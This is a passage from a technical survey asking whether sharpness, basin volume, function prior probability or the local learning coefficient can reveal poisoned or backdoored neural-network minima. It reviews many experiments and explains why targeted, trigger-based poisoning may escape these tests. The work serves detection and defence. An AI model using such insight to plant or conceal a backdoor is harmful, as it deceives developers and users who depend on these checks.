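Mason-Williams and colleagues examined this more systematically in the 2025 study that also varied how tightly a boundary fit between two classes. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under six conditions, with ten random seeds each. Each seed fixed the initial weights and the order of training examples across conditions. The table shows average results. They measured sharpness by relative flatness, which, despite its name, is higher for sharper minima. SAM is sharpness-aware minimization, and augmentation means training on randomly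 rotated and cropped images.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

In all 15 pairs of conditions, the condition with the sharper minimum has the higher test accuracy, so τ between sharpness and test error is −1. Each form of regularization made the minimum significantly sharper than training without it.

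Part of the increase in sharpness may come from lower confidence. The six conditions had the same training budget but ended at different training losses. The augmented models fit the training data less closely, and cross-entropy curvature is higher for less confident models. Even models with 100% training accuracy can differ in confidence. The experiment therefore shows that sharpness can mislead when training methods differ, but it does not show that sharper models would still be better if their training losses were equal.

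The pattern also has exceptions. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while another sharpness measure, the Fisher-Rao norm, fell from 0.479 to 0.427. Among CIFAR-10 models trained without regularization, flatter ones tended to have smaller generalization gaps, but models trained with augmentation and SAM showed no such trend. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

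### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not produced a measure that predicts test error in every setting. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, because small changes to training can alter them greatly while test error barely changes. Their main example is the path norm, a measure of weight size that stays the same when ReLU layers are rescaled. For a ResNet-50 trained on small samples of clothing pictures, the path norm was around 100,000 with one optimizer and around 0.1 with another at the same learning rate.

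They also studied a PAC-Bayes measure that compares the size of the weights with the amount of random noise the network tolerates. It was more stable, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' errors on these datasets differed widely. Zhang and Louis report that PAC-Bayes measures of this kind are typically also insensitive to corrupted labels, a serious weakness in a test for poisoning.

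*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) examines about 350 stationary points and finds that an upper bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is associated with test performance. The bound was small at about 90% of the points, and the outliers with large values had badly distorted decision boundaries. Very high sharpness may therefore be a useful warning even if moderate differences in sharpness are not.

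### What this means for a poisoning test

A developer cannot choose one sharpness threshold for all models. If full-batch training at η = 0.01 reaches the edge of stability, the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian will be near 2/η = 200 for clean and poisoned runs alike. This limit applies to the whole training loss, including the poisoned examples, so the curvature on clean data alone can differ. Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned and the poisoned examples have a curvature of 5,000 in the sharpest direction. For the total to be 200, the clean examples must have a curvature of (200 − 50)/0.99, or about 152, in that direction. On clean data, the poisoned model would look flatter there than an honestly trained model at 200.

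The suspect model should therefore be compared with clean models that have the same architecture, task, optimizer, learning rate schedule, batch size, weight decay, dropout and augmentation. The schedule matters because sharpness can rise after a drop in the learning rate. The models should also reach a similar training loss and use equally large training sets, since larger datasets can lead to sharper minima. Matching the dataset size is difficult for a developer whose trusted data is only a small part of the full dataset.

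If an honestly trained model is compared with 19 reference models that differ from it only in random seed and training sample, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the sharpest. A developer who flags any model sharper than all 19 references would therefore wrongly flag 5% of honestly trained models. How often this rule would catch a poisoned model depends on whether poisoning changes sharpness by more than the ordinary variation between runs.

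Sharpness can fail to reveal a fault even when the models being compared are closely matched. Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied 50 copies of BERT, a language model, which other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On one set of sentences designed to expose reliance on shortcuts, their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. None of these models had a planted backdoor, but like a backdoored model and a clean one, they performed similarly on ordinary inputs and very differently on unusual ones.

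## Are minima that fit the clean data but fail on new data sharper?

Minima that fit the clean data but fail on new data are usually sharper, but not always. Networks trained to fit clean examples and also give wrong answers on many other inputs typically ended in much sharper minima than ordinary networks. But in one experiment that started from memorized random labels, the minima that generalized poorly were flatter than those that generalized well. Changing the optimizer can also remove the correlation between sharpness and test error.

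All the trained networks compared here classify their clean training examples perfectly or almost perfectly. If a network is also confident about each example, the loss and gradient on each are near zero, and so is the gradient over the whole clean set. These networks are therefore examples of points that look like minima on the clean data but do badly on new data.

### Starting from memorized random labels

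Liu and colleagues produced bad minima by training networks on random labels before the correct ones. For the random-label phase, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They then trained on the correct labels using SGD without augmentation, momentum or weight decay.

The experiments covered four architectures on four image datasets. The networks generally reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy was lower than that of networks trained from a random start, by up to 40% on CIFAR-100. DenseNet lost less accuracy than the other three architectures. On CIFAR-10, making more randomly labeled copies of each image lowered test accuracy further.

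The damage lasts because plain SGD hardly moves the weights away from the bad start. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the starting and final weights, divided by the length of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.95 from a random start and only 0.21 from the random-label start. Training changed the weights just enough to classify the training images correctly.

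Common additions to SGD restore most of the lost test accuracy, as the table shows for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Momentum adds a running total of earlier steps to each step.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
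| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three additions, the relative distance from the random-label start rose to 12.4. Part of that increase occurs because weight decay shrinks the final weights, which are in the denominator of the distance. Still, the accuracy figures show that a developer who trains in the standard way is unlikely to stay stuck in such a minimum.

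Liu and colleagues found that small changes to the input caused errors more easily in the bad networks, which suggests narrow margins. By the margin argument, the bad minima should then be sharper, but Liu and colleagues did not measure curvature.

Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*. They used the random-label start on networks with about 100,000 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. The tasks included classifying points in the plane that came from three clusters and telling apart the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 7. The table shows averages over five runs.

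| | Points, ordinary start | Points, random-label start | Digits, ordinary start | Digits, random-label start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.176 | 0.003 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.114 | 0.002 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of eigenvectors aligned with training gradients | 5.5% | 15.6% | 3.7% | 10.9% |

On both tasks, the badly generalizing networks had a much lower trace and largest eigenvalue. Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this to longer training, since these networks needed the most passes through the data. On the points task, their weight vectors were also about five times as long as those of the ordinary networks, which may have made their predictions more confident and so lowered the curvature.

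The last row of the table gives the correct order. For each eigenvector of the Hessian, the researchers computed how closely the gradients of individual training examples aligned with it, then counted the eigenvectors whose average alignment was clearly above zero. They found that moving the weights along one of the top eigenvectors shifts a particular section of the decision boundary. An intricate boundary has more sections, so it takes more eigenvectors to describe. In these networks, the count was a better sign of failure on new data than the size of the curvatures. However, it depends on gradients at the training examples, so it can miss a complicated boundary far from them.

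### Leaving a bad minimum by adding noise

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, found the expected link between sharpness and poor test accuracy. They started a ResNet18 at a minimum made by Liu and colleagues' method, with zero training loss on CIFAR-10 and 48% test accuracy. Plain SGD stays at such a point because the gradient is zero on every batch. They then continued training while flipping labels with probability 0.2, drawing new flips at every step. The weights moved away, the trace of the Hessian (a measure of sharpness) fell, and test accuracy rose to within 1% of an ordinary run's.

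Their theory explains why this noise favors flat minima. Near a perfect fit, training with label noise behaves approximately like gradient descent on

L(w) + (ησ²/B) · R(w)

where η is the step size, σ² is the strength of the noise, B is the batch size, and R(w) is close to tr(H)/4 when η is small. The noise shakes the weights most in directions to which the network's outputs are most sensitive. Averaged over many steps, this shaking pushes the weights toward places where the outputs are less sensitive. An attacker's wrong labels don't have this effect, because they stay the same throughout training and the network can memorize them.

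Test accuracy and the trace were strongly correlated in these runs, but both changed as training went on, so the correlation doesn't establish a level of curvature that separates good networks from bad ones.

Differences in confidence might explain why Damian and colleagues' result points in the opposite direction from Sabanayagam and colleagues'. Random label flips discourage very confident predictions. With two classes and a flip probability of 0.2, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Curvature may then depend less on training time and more on the decision boundary. The two teams also used different networks and data, so this is only a possible explanation.

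### Training on deliberately wrong answers

A more direct way to make a bad minimum is to keep the poison in the training loss until the end. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, minimized

L_clean(w) + γ · L_attack(w)

where L_attack is the average loss on an "attack set" of wrongly labeled examples and γ sets its weight. A large network can bring both terms close to zero. Wu and colleagues varied γ and the size of the attack set to obtain networks that fit the clean examples equally well but had very different test accuracy.

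Wu and colleagues measured the Hessian using a convolutional network with 3,781 weights. The clean set contained 512 handwritten digits, which left the rest of the MNIST training set available for the attack. Among three networks with 100% accuracy on the clean set, those that did worse on new data had much larger top eigenvalues. The team then trained dozens of networks on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and scored each by the sum of the logarithms of its largest eigenvalues. Networks with higher scores generally had lower test accuracy.

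The pattern also held for a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights, trained on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with the other 40,000 training images as the attack set. The researchers could not compute all of the Hessian's eigenvalues for a network that large, so they estimated the Hessian's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

They support the link with a theorem for two-layer networks of the form f(x) = Σ aₖ·φ(bₖ·x + cₖ), where φ is a function such as ReLU. With squared loss, a near-perfect fit and enough training examples,

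2 · (average of ‖∇ₓf‖²) ≤ ‖B‖⁴ + ‖H_c‖²

approximately. The left side measures how steeply the output changes as the input changes. B contains the input weights bₖ, H_c is the part of the Hessian that concerns the constants cₖ, and both norms are Frobenius norms. A function that changes steeply across inputs must therefore have large input weights or large curvature. The approximation can be poor for exactly the functions at issue, because a network may be smooth at its training examples and steep between them.

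Huang and colleagues used a different poison term. Their loss was

(1 − β) · average of −ln p(x, y) over clean examples + β · average of −ln(1 − p(x, y)) over poison examples

where p(x, y) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, while the second is lowest when the network gives the correct label no probability at all. The poison examples came from the same distribution as the clean ones. The "poison factor" β is the share of each training batch that they made up, and raising it lowered test accuracy.

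The effect is easiest to see on the swiss roll, a set of points in the plane whose two classes form intertwined spirals. An ordinary six-layer network drew a boundary midway between the spirals. The poisoned network also classified the training points correctly, but many of them sat on small "islands" surrounded by the other class or at the tips of narrow "peninsulas". The narrow margins around these points made the minimum sharp.

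Huang and colleagues found such minima close to the path of ordinary training. They saved the weights of an ordinary run after every tenth pass through the data, then trained on the poisoned loss from each saved point. Each time, they reached a nearby minimum that fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test points, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for the ordinary run when it ended.

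Researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on SVHN with the same initial weights and settings apart from the poison factor. The poison came from a separate set of 531,000 images. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy, but the unpoisoned one scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. The loss rose much more steeply around the poisoned minimum than around the other, even after filter normalization to correct for the scale of the weights. The researchers also estimated basin volumes from how far the weights could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss reached 0.1. The estimated volumes of the good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of the bad ones.

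That figure makes the difference in sharpness seem larger than it is, because volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius. With 270,000 weights, about the number in the ResNet-18 that the same team trained on CIFAR-10, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. If both basins are quadratic bowls, this corresponds to a 19% difference in curvature.

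Flatness also led training to a worse solution in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who arranged two classes in rings and moved the inner rings very close together. A simple circular boundary would have separated the rings and been the better solution, but it would have passed very near many training points, making the minimum sharp. SGD instead found networks whose boundaries carved out individual points of one class and stayed well away from the more numerous points of the other.

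### When the optimizer breaks the link

In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) used attack sets to test whether sharpness tracks test error across a wide range. They reduced each task to two classes, separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and cars from cats in CIFAR-10. The clean sets had 500 digits or 5,000 photographs, and the attack sets ranged from empty to the size of the clean set. Larger attack sets raised test error, while the networks still fit every clean example.

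The team measured each network's sharpness when it first reached zero training error, using a small box around the weights, much as Keskar and colleagues had done. With plain SGD, sharper networks tended to have higher test error, though the points were widely scattered. Gradient descent on the full dataset gave a similar result.

For a small fully connected network, the correlation broke down under several other optimizers:

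- Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight
- RMSProp and Adagrad, which also adapt step sizes
- SGD with momentum
- Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find wide basins

These comparisons were between networks trained with the same optimizer, so matching the optimizer of a suspect model and its references would not have solved the problem. Measuring sharpness by the largest eigenvalue or the product of the top 50 eigenvalues did not restore the correlation under Adam. Adam weakened the correlation less for a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 task, but that test covered a narrower range because attack sets of more than 2,500 images were hard to fit with Adam.

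Training for longer reduced sharpness but did not change these patterns. With SGD, the correlation remained after 100 to 500 extra passes through the data, and with Adam it remained poor. The differences in sharpness between networks trained with SGD were therefore not due only to when the researchers measured it.

Zhang and colleagues also rescaled a trained network's layers by a factor of 5.9 and continued training it with SGD. Sharpness jumped and then quickly fell back. This suggests that ordinary training tends to move away from very unbalanced weights.

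### The probability of the function

Zhang and colleagues propose the prior probability P(f) as an alternative to sharpness. P(f) is the chance that a network with random initial weights computes the function f before training. In practice, f is the list of the trained network's outputs on a fixed set of training and test inputs. Random weights produce some functions far more often than others, and simple ones tend to be common. A network that fits the clean data but gives wrong answers elsewhere usually computes a more complicated function, so its P(f) is much lower.

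A bound similar to the one for short descriptions connects P(f) to test error. With 95% confidence, every function that fits n clean training examples perfectly has

error ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + 3.0] / n

With n = 500, a function with P(f) = e⁻¹⁰⁰ has an error of at most 21%, while for P(f) = e⁻²⁰⁰ the limit is 41%. The experiments showed that the real error also rises as P(f) falls, which the bound alone doesn't show. The logarithm of P(f) tracked test error closely under every optimizer the team tried, including those for which sharpness failed. Rescaling a network's layers doesn't change the function, so it cannot change P(f).

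This makes P(f) attractive as a test for a poisoned minimum, and a developer could use it on fresh inputs without knowing their correct labels. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues approximated P(f) with formulas for infinitely wide networks, which required too much computation for large training sets. The largest set in their experiments had 10,000 clean images. The fresh inputs must also include some on which the model misbehaves. If none of them carries a backdoor's trigger, f contains only the model's normal answers.

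### Other differences between the good and bad networks

The poisoned networks in these experiments may also be less confident about many clean examples, because they have to change their answers within a short distance of them. Some of their extra sharpness may therefore come from lower confidence.

Basin volume is also very sensitive to small differences in clean loss. Suppose two quadratic basins have the same curvature, but their minimum clean losses are 0 and 0.01. With a loss cutoff of 0.1, the second basin's radius is √0.9 times the first's, or about 5% smaller. With 270,000 weights, that alone makes its volume more than 6,000 orders of magnitude smaller.

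The poisoned networks also had to fit more examples. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) replicated and extended Huang and colleagues' work in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They found that adding correctly labeled examples also led to smaller basins on the original data, even though test accuracy improved. Small amounts of poison shrank the basins more than the same number of correct examples did, so the number of examples does not explain the whole effect.

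The experiments give good evidence that heavy poisoning tends to sharpen the minimum when the wrong answers remain in the training loss. Several teams found this with different networks, datasets and measures. The evidence that sharpness works as a general test is weaker, because the random-label networks could be flatter than ordinary ones and the optimizer could hide the difference.

### Small and targeted poisoning

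In most of these experiments, the researchers wanted the network to be wrong on a large share of all inputs, which forces the decision boundary to be intricate nearly everywhere. The boundary has to pass between a clean example and a nearby poisoned example whenever the network must give them different answers. With a large attack set, many clean examples have such a neighbor.

An attack on a few inputs constrains the boundary far less. Suppose each of 10,000 clean examples normally contributes 1 to the trace of the Hessian before averaging, and a nearby poisoned example raises that contribution to 100. The average rises from 1 to 100 if every clean example has such a neighbor, but only to 1.02 if just two do. Ordinary variation between runs can easily hide a 2% change. For the digit networks that Sabanayagam and colleagues trained normally, the standard deviation of the trace across runs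 was about three quarters of its mean.

Wu and colleagues found that their eigenvalue score separated networks with very different test accuracy, but that it was almost impossible to use the score to distinguish minima that generalized equally well. A successful targeted attack leaves overall test accuracy nearly unchanged, so the score would have the same difficulty distinguishing poisoned models from clean ones.

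Fan and colleagues provide some evidence that lighter poisoning also shrinks the basins. With clean sets of 5,000 or 6,000 images, adding wrongly labeled images equal to about 3% of the clean set shrank them noticeably, except in some runs on CIFAR-10. They trained with a variant of Adam, so the failure that Zhang and colleagues found under Adam may depend on how one measures flatness. But 3% is thousands of times the poisoned share that Souly and colleagues needed to implant a backdoor in their largest language model, and the wrong labels in these experiments did not serve one coordinated goal. A backdoor can also use a trigger that keeps poisoned inputs far from clean ones, so the boundary near the clean examples need not become intricate.

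### Stationary points that do not fit the clean data

The experiments also leave out bad stationary points with a high clean loss. Fitting the data perfectly puts a constraint on the Hessian that does not apply elsewhere. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², Wu and colleagues split the Hessian into two parts:

H = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ + average of (f − y) ∇²f

When the network fits the data perfectly, f equals y on every example and the second part is zero. The curvature then depends only on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, which is why it can reveal an intricate function. When the network makes errors, the second part can raise or lower the curvature, which makes the curvature harder to interpret.

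A bad stationary point can be completely flat. In the two-weight network w₂ · relu(w₁x), the good minimum at (1, 1) has a largest curvature of 2. At (−1, 1), the hidden unit is off, so the output is 0. Small changes to either weight leave the output at 0 and the loss at 0.5, so the gradient and all curvatures are zero. A test that favors flat points would choose (−1, 1), but comparing clean losses would show that it is worse.

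Basin volume has a different problem at such points. Huang and colleagues define it with a fixed cutoff, so a point with a clean loss above 0.1 has no basin, whatever the shape of the loss around it. A cutoff set relative to the loss at the point would give it a basin, but the volume could be very large for a point as flat as (−1, 1).

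## Does the volume of a basin separate good from poisoned minima better than curvature?

Basin volume has separated good minima from heavily poisoned ones in several experiments, but these experiments do not show that it works better than curvature. The usual volume estimate depends mostly on the average curvature. A basin can also be small because the network has learned more, so its volume is informative only when compared with that of a clean model trained the same way on a similar amount of data.

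### The volume hypothesis

Interest in basin volume comes from the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 to explain why training so rarely ends in a bad minimum. The hypothesis is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data fill a much larger part of weight space than those that do badly. Gradient descent would then find good networks mainly because they take up more of the space.

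Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. With about 76,000 weights, there are far too many networks to check one by one, so the researchers used a random walk through the networks, with a penalty on each combination of training and test accuracy that grew with every visit. Once the walk spent equal time on every combination, the size of each penalty showed how many networks had that combination. The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all their MNIST training digits with the test accuracy that gradient descent reached.

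| Training examples | Most common accuracy among perfect fits | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap narrowed with more data in most of the comparisons, so volume may explain more of training's success on large datasets. But even with 600 examples, the typical network that fits the data is 13.5 points worse than the one gradient descent finds.

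The hypothesis is about the total volume of all good networks, but a developer can measure only the basin around one network. The hypothesis could hold even if each good network had a small basin, as long as there were enough of them. It also offers no protection against an attacker, because poisoned examples change the loss that training minimizes and may make it easy to reach a point that would be very hard to find on the clean loss.

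### Estimating volume from random directions

Huang and colleagues' estimate uses the distance r(u) at which the loss crosses the cutoff in a random direction u. With n weights, the volume is

V = ωₙ · average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions u

where ωₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

Huang and colleagues trained a network with 269,722 weights on CIFAR-10. In a network of that size, a basin 10% wider in every direction has 1.1²⁶⁹⁷²², or about 10¹¹¹⁶⁵, times the volume. But raising the ratio of widths to the power n, the number of weights, adds no information, because it also magnifies ordinary variation between runs. A 1% difference in radius between two random seeds becomes a difference in volume of about 1,166 orders of magnitude. Dividing the logarithm of the volume by n removes this magnification and shows more accurately how different two basins are.

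Because of the same power, the largest radius in the sample almost entirely determines the average, so a small basin can look large if one random direction lines up with a rare flat one.

Usually, though, the estimate is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, explain why with a quadratic bowl. If the curvatures are h₁, …, hₙ and the cutoff is c above the minimum, the radius satisfies

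½ r² (h₁u₁² + … + hₙuₙ²) = c

In high dimensions, a random direction has a small component along every axis, so the sum in brackets is nearly always close to the average curvature, tr(H)/n. This gives r² ≈ 2cn/tr(H), so the estimate depends on the trace, while the true volume depends on the product of the curvatures. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with 1,000 weights.

| | Minimum C | Minimum D |
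|---|---|---|
| Curvatures | 500 of 100, 500 of 0.01 | 1,000 of 10 |
| Average curvature | 50 | 10 |
| True volume, relative to D | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1 |
| Estimate from a typical direction, relative to D | 10⁻³⁵⁰ | 1 |

C has by far the larger basin, but the estimator ranks D first, as the trace does. Sampling directions that point almost entirely along C's flat axes would correct the average, but they are so rare that no practical sample contains one.

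For a basin shaped roughly like a quadratic bowl, the plain estimate therefore gives a developer little information beyond the trace. It can also take more computation. Hutchinson's method can estimate the trace from about 100 Hessian-vector products, while each volume that Fan and colleagues measured took 50,000 passes of the dataset through the network.

The formula also counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without crossing the cutoff, so it misses the rest of a curved valley. The volume is often infinite without that restriction, and sometimes even with it. For example, Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels in a set of handwritten digits were always blank, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the output.

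Rescaling is less of a problem for this straight-line volume than for curvature, but it can still change the volume. Fan and colleagues calculated that for a model with two weights that multiply each other, the volume is the same at every rescaled version of a minimum. This is because stretching one axis by α and shrinking the other by α keeps lines straight and leaves areas unchanged. By the same argument, if two layers have m₁ and m₂ weights, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α multiplies the volume by α^(m₁ − m₂). For layers with 75,000 and 600 weights, rescaling by 10% changes the volume by about 3,080 orders of magnitude without changing any output. Filter normalization corrects for this.

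### Measuring behavior instead of loss

Scherlis and Belrose replace the loss with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original network's predictions and the perturbed network's, averaged over a set of inputs. The resulting neighborhood contains nearby weights that give almost the same predictions, whether those predictions are right or wrong.

This has practical advantages for a suspect model. The inputs don't need labels. The divergence is never negative and is zero at the original weights, so its gradient there is also zero, even if the clean loss still has a slope. The neighborhood also exists when the clean loss is above the fixed cutoff that would define a basin.

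Confidence can still distort the comparison, as it does for curvature. With two classes, the KL divergence has the same second derivative with respect to the logit as the logistic loss, so a more confident network can have a larger neighborhood than a less confident one that makes the same decisions.

Scherlis and Belrose weight each region by the probability that the network's random initialization would land in it, which avoids infinite volumes. The resulting "local volume" is a probability, which they estimate at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million for Pythia 31M, a small language model. Local volume is similar to P(f), the prior probability that Zhang and colleagues used, but it includes only the weights around one network instead of all the weights that compute a function.

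The negative logarithm of the local volume is also a description length. For the image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose tested, this length was millions of bits, far too many for 50,000 labeled images to guarantee a low test error. The volume is therefore useful for comparing networks, but it does not guarantee a low test error for any of them.

Their remedy for the underestimate is importance sampling, which draws flat directions more often and then corrects for having done so. They multiply a random unit vector u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu, and replace r(u)ⁿ in the average with

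r(v/‖v‖)ⁿ / ‖v‖ⁿ

For a quadratic bowl, the best P is proportional to H^(−1/2). For minimum C, this P shrinks the steep components of u tenfold and stretches the flat ones tenfold, so every direction gives the exact volume. Large networks need a P that takes less compute, so Scherlis and Belrose build it from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores.

It is easy to check whether a given P helps, because a much larger volume estimate is almost certainly better. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ. On a network with 4,810 weights, using the full Hessian hardly improved on plain sampling, while using only its diagonal entries helped a lot. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising, and they do not know how close even their best estimates are to the true volume. They also report the estimates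 from plain sampling, in case a sophisticated P works better for one network than another.

### A poisoned image classifier

Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on a 3.4-million-weight version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and poisoned another with Huang and colleagues' method. They measured both networks' basin volumes on 1,024 held-out images. The poisoned network had the smaller volume with and without importance sampling, although the measurement included none of the poison examples.

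They also measured the volumes on clean training images. The two networks behaved indistinguishably on these images, so accuracy could not have distinguished them, but the poisoned network again had the smaller volume. This is the most important result for a developer whose only trusted examples were in the training set. The measurement required only forward passes through the network.

For much of training, the poisoned network's volume was larger than the unpoisoned network's, and it fell below only at around 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose explain that volume tends to fall as a network learns, and that the poison at first only slowed learning. Later the poisoned network overfit, which required more precise weights. The volumes switched order at about the same time as the losses on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply, so volume gave no early warning. Comparing volumes after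 an equal number of steps can mislead if one network has learned less by then.

The choice of cutoff can also make the results misleading. Most of the measurements used a KL divergence of 0.01. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, the poisoned network's measured volume plunged because the search for the radius had reached the limits of the computer's numerical precision. That drop could be mistaken for strong evidence of poisoning.

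For cutoffs c between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the estimated volume grew roughly in proportion to c^(n/2), as it would for a quadratic bowl. Over that range, the curvatures of the KL divergence should largely determine the volume. Any advantage of volume over the trace or the largest eigenvalue would then come mostly from combining the curvatures differently. Scherlis and Belrose did not compare volume with those measures on the same networks. They also describe only one poisoned and one ordinary ConvNeXt, so it is unclear how often variation between runs would reverse the order of their volumes.

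### Good networks in small basins

Fan and colleagues' experiments show that a small volume is not by itself evidence of poisoning. They measured loss basins, mostly with a cutoff of 0.1 and 500 random directions. Adding about 3% of mislabeled images shrank these basins except in some CIFAR-10 runs. Fan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the networks' low test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and to numerical error.

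But correct data had a similar effect. In one comparison, they measured basins on the loss over 60 MNIST images. Networks trained on only those 60 images had larger basins than networks trained on all 60,000, so selecting for volume would have favored them, but their test accuracy was only 67.5%, compared with 97.7%. The average and smallest radii gave the same ranking as the volume, so the ranking was not caused by high dimensions amplifying small differences in radius.

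For MNIST networks, each measured on its own training set, the largest radius was roughly proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training examples. Doubling the dataset therefore shrinks the radius by about 12%. In these networks, which have about 235,000 weights, that reduces the volume by about 13,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues reported a gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude between good and poisoned minima, so doubling the amount of correct data can produce a gap of that size.

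Volume can also fall while a network improves on a fixed dataset. In "grokking", a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. Fan and colleagues studied this with arithmetic modulo 97. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and the volume shrank steadily. They suggest that the final network uses a simple algorithm that still needs precisely set weights.

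A small volume thus means that the network's behavior on the chosen inputs depends on precise weights, which can result from poison or from better learning. To tell which, a developer again needs a clean reference that matches the suspect, including in dataset size and training length. A reference trained only on a small trusted subset would tend to have a larger basin than the suspect even if all the remaining data were clean. The power law cannot reliably correct for this difference, because its exponent changed from −0.18 to −0.26 when Fan and colleagues lowered the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01.

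Even when minima are trained on the same data, basin volume predicts test accuracy only imperfectly. On a fixed MNIST training set, smaller batches led to larger basins and higher test accuracy, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. But across 50 random initializations, the relationship between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the size of the training set.

Fresh data do not solve the problem for loss basins either. When Fan and colleagues added examples that a network had not trained on, its loss often rose above the cutoff, which left even good networks without a basin. KL neighborhoods avoid this difficulty.

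### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, written λ, describes how quickly a basin shrinks as the cutoff falls, instead of how large it is at one cutoff. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through

V(c) ∝ c^λ as c approaches 0

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, while for w₁²w₂⁴ it is 1/4. Lowering the cutoff 10,000-fold makes the first basin 10,000 times smaller but the second only 10 times smaller.

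For a quadratic bowl with no zero curvatures, λ is n/2 however steep the sides are. Unlike sharpness, it measures how many directions in weight space affect the loss and how strongly the flattest ones do. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the largest curvatures there are 2 and about 100.

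The definition requires vanishingly small cutoffs, so in practice researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near w:

λ ≈ (N / ln N) · (average loss at the sampled weights − L(w))

Here N is the number of training examples. The sampling method takes gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back toward w. So the estimate is close to average sharpness, except that the perturbations favor directions where the loss stays low.

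Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on networks with purely linear layers, for which theory gives the true λ, and found them accurate for up to 100 million weights. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to almost zero. Nobody knows the true λ for these networks, so they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share most of their setup. These experiments did not involve poisoned data.

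The link between λ and test error also depends on conditions that an attacker can break. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), λ/N is the leading term of the generalization error in Bayesian learning, which averages predictions over all plausible weights. An attacker who steers a single training run toward a chosen point produces one set of weights instead of that average.

A low λ does not guarantee a simple function either. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) constructs a model in which a random lookup table has a λ of 1/16, while another function has a λ of 1/2. The coefficient measures how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, so an unusual architecture can give a complicated function a low λ.

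### Scoring individual examples

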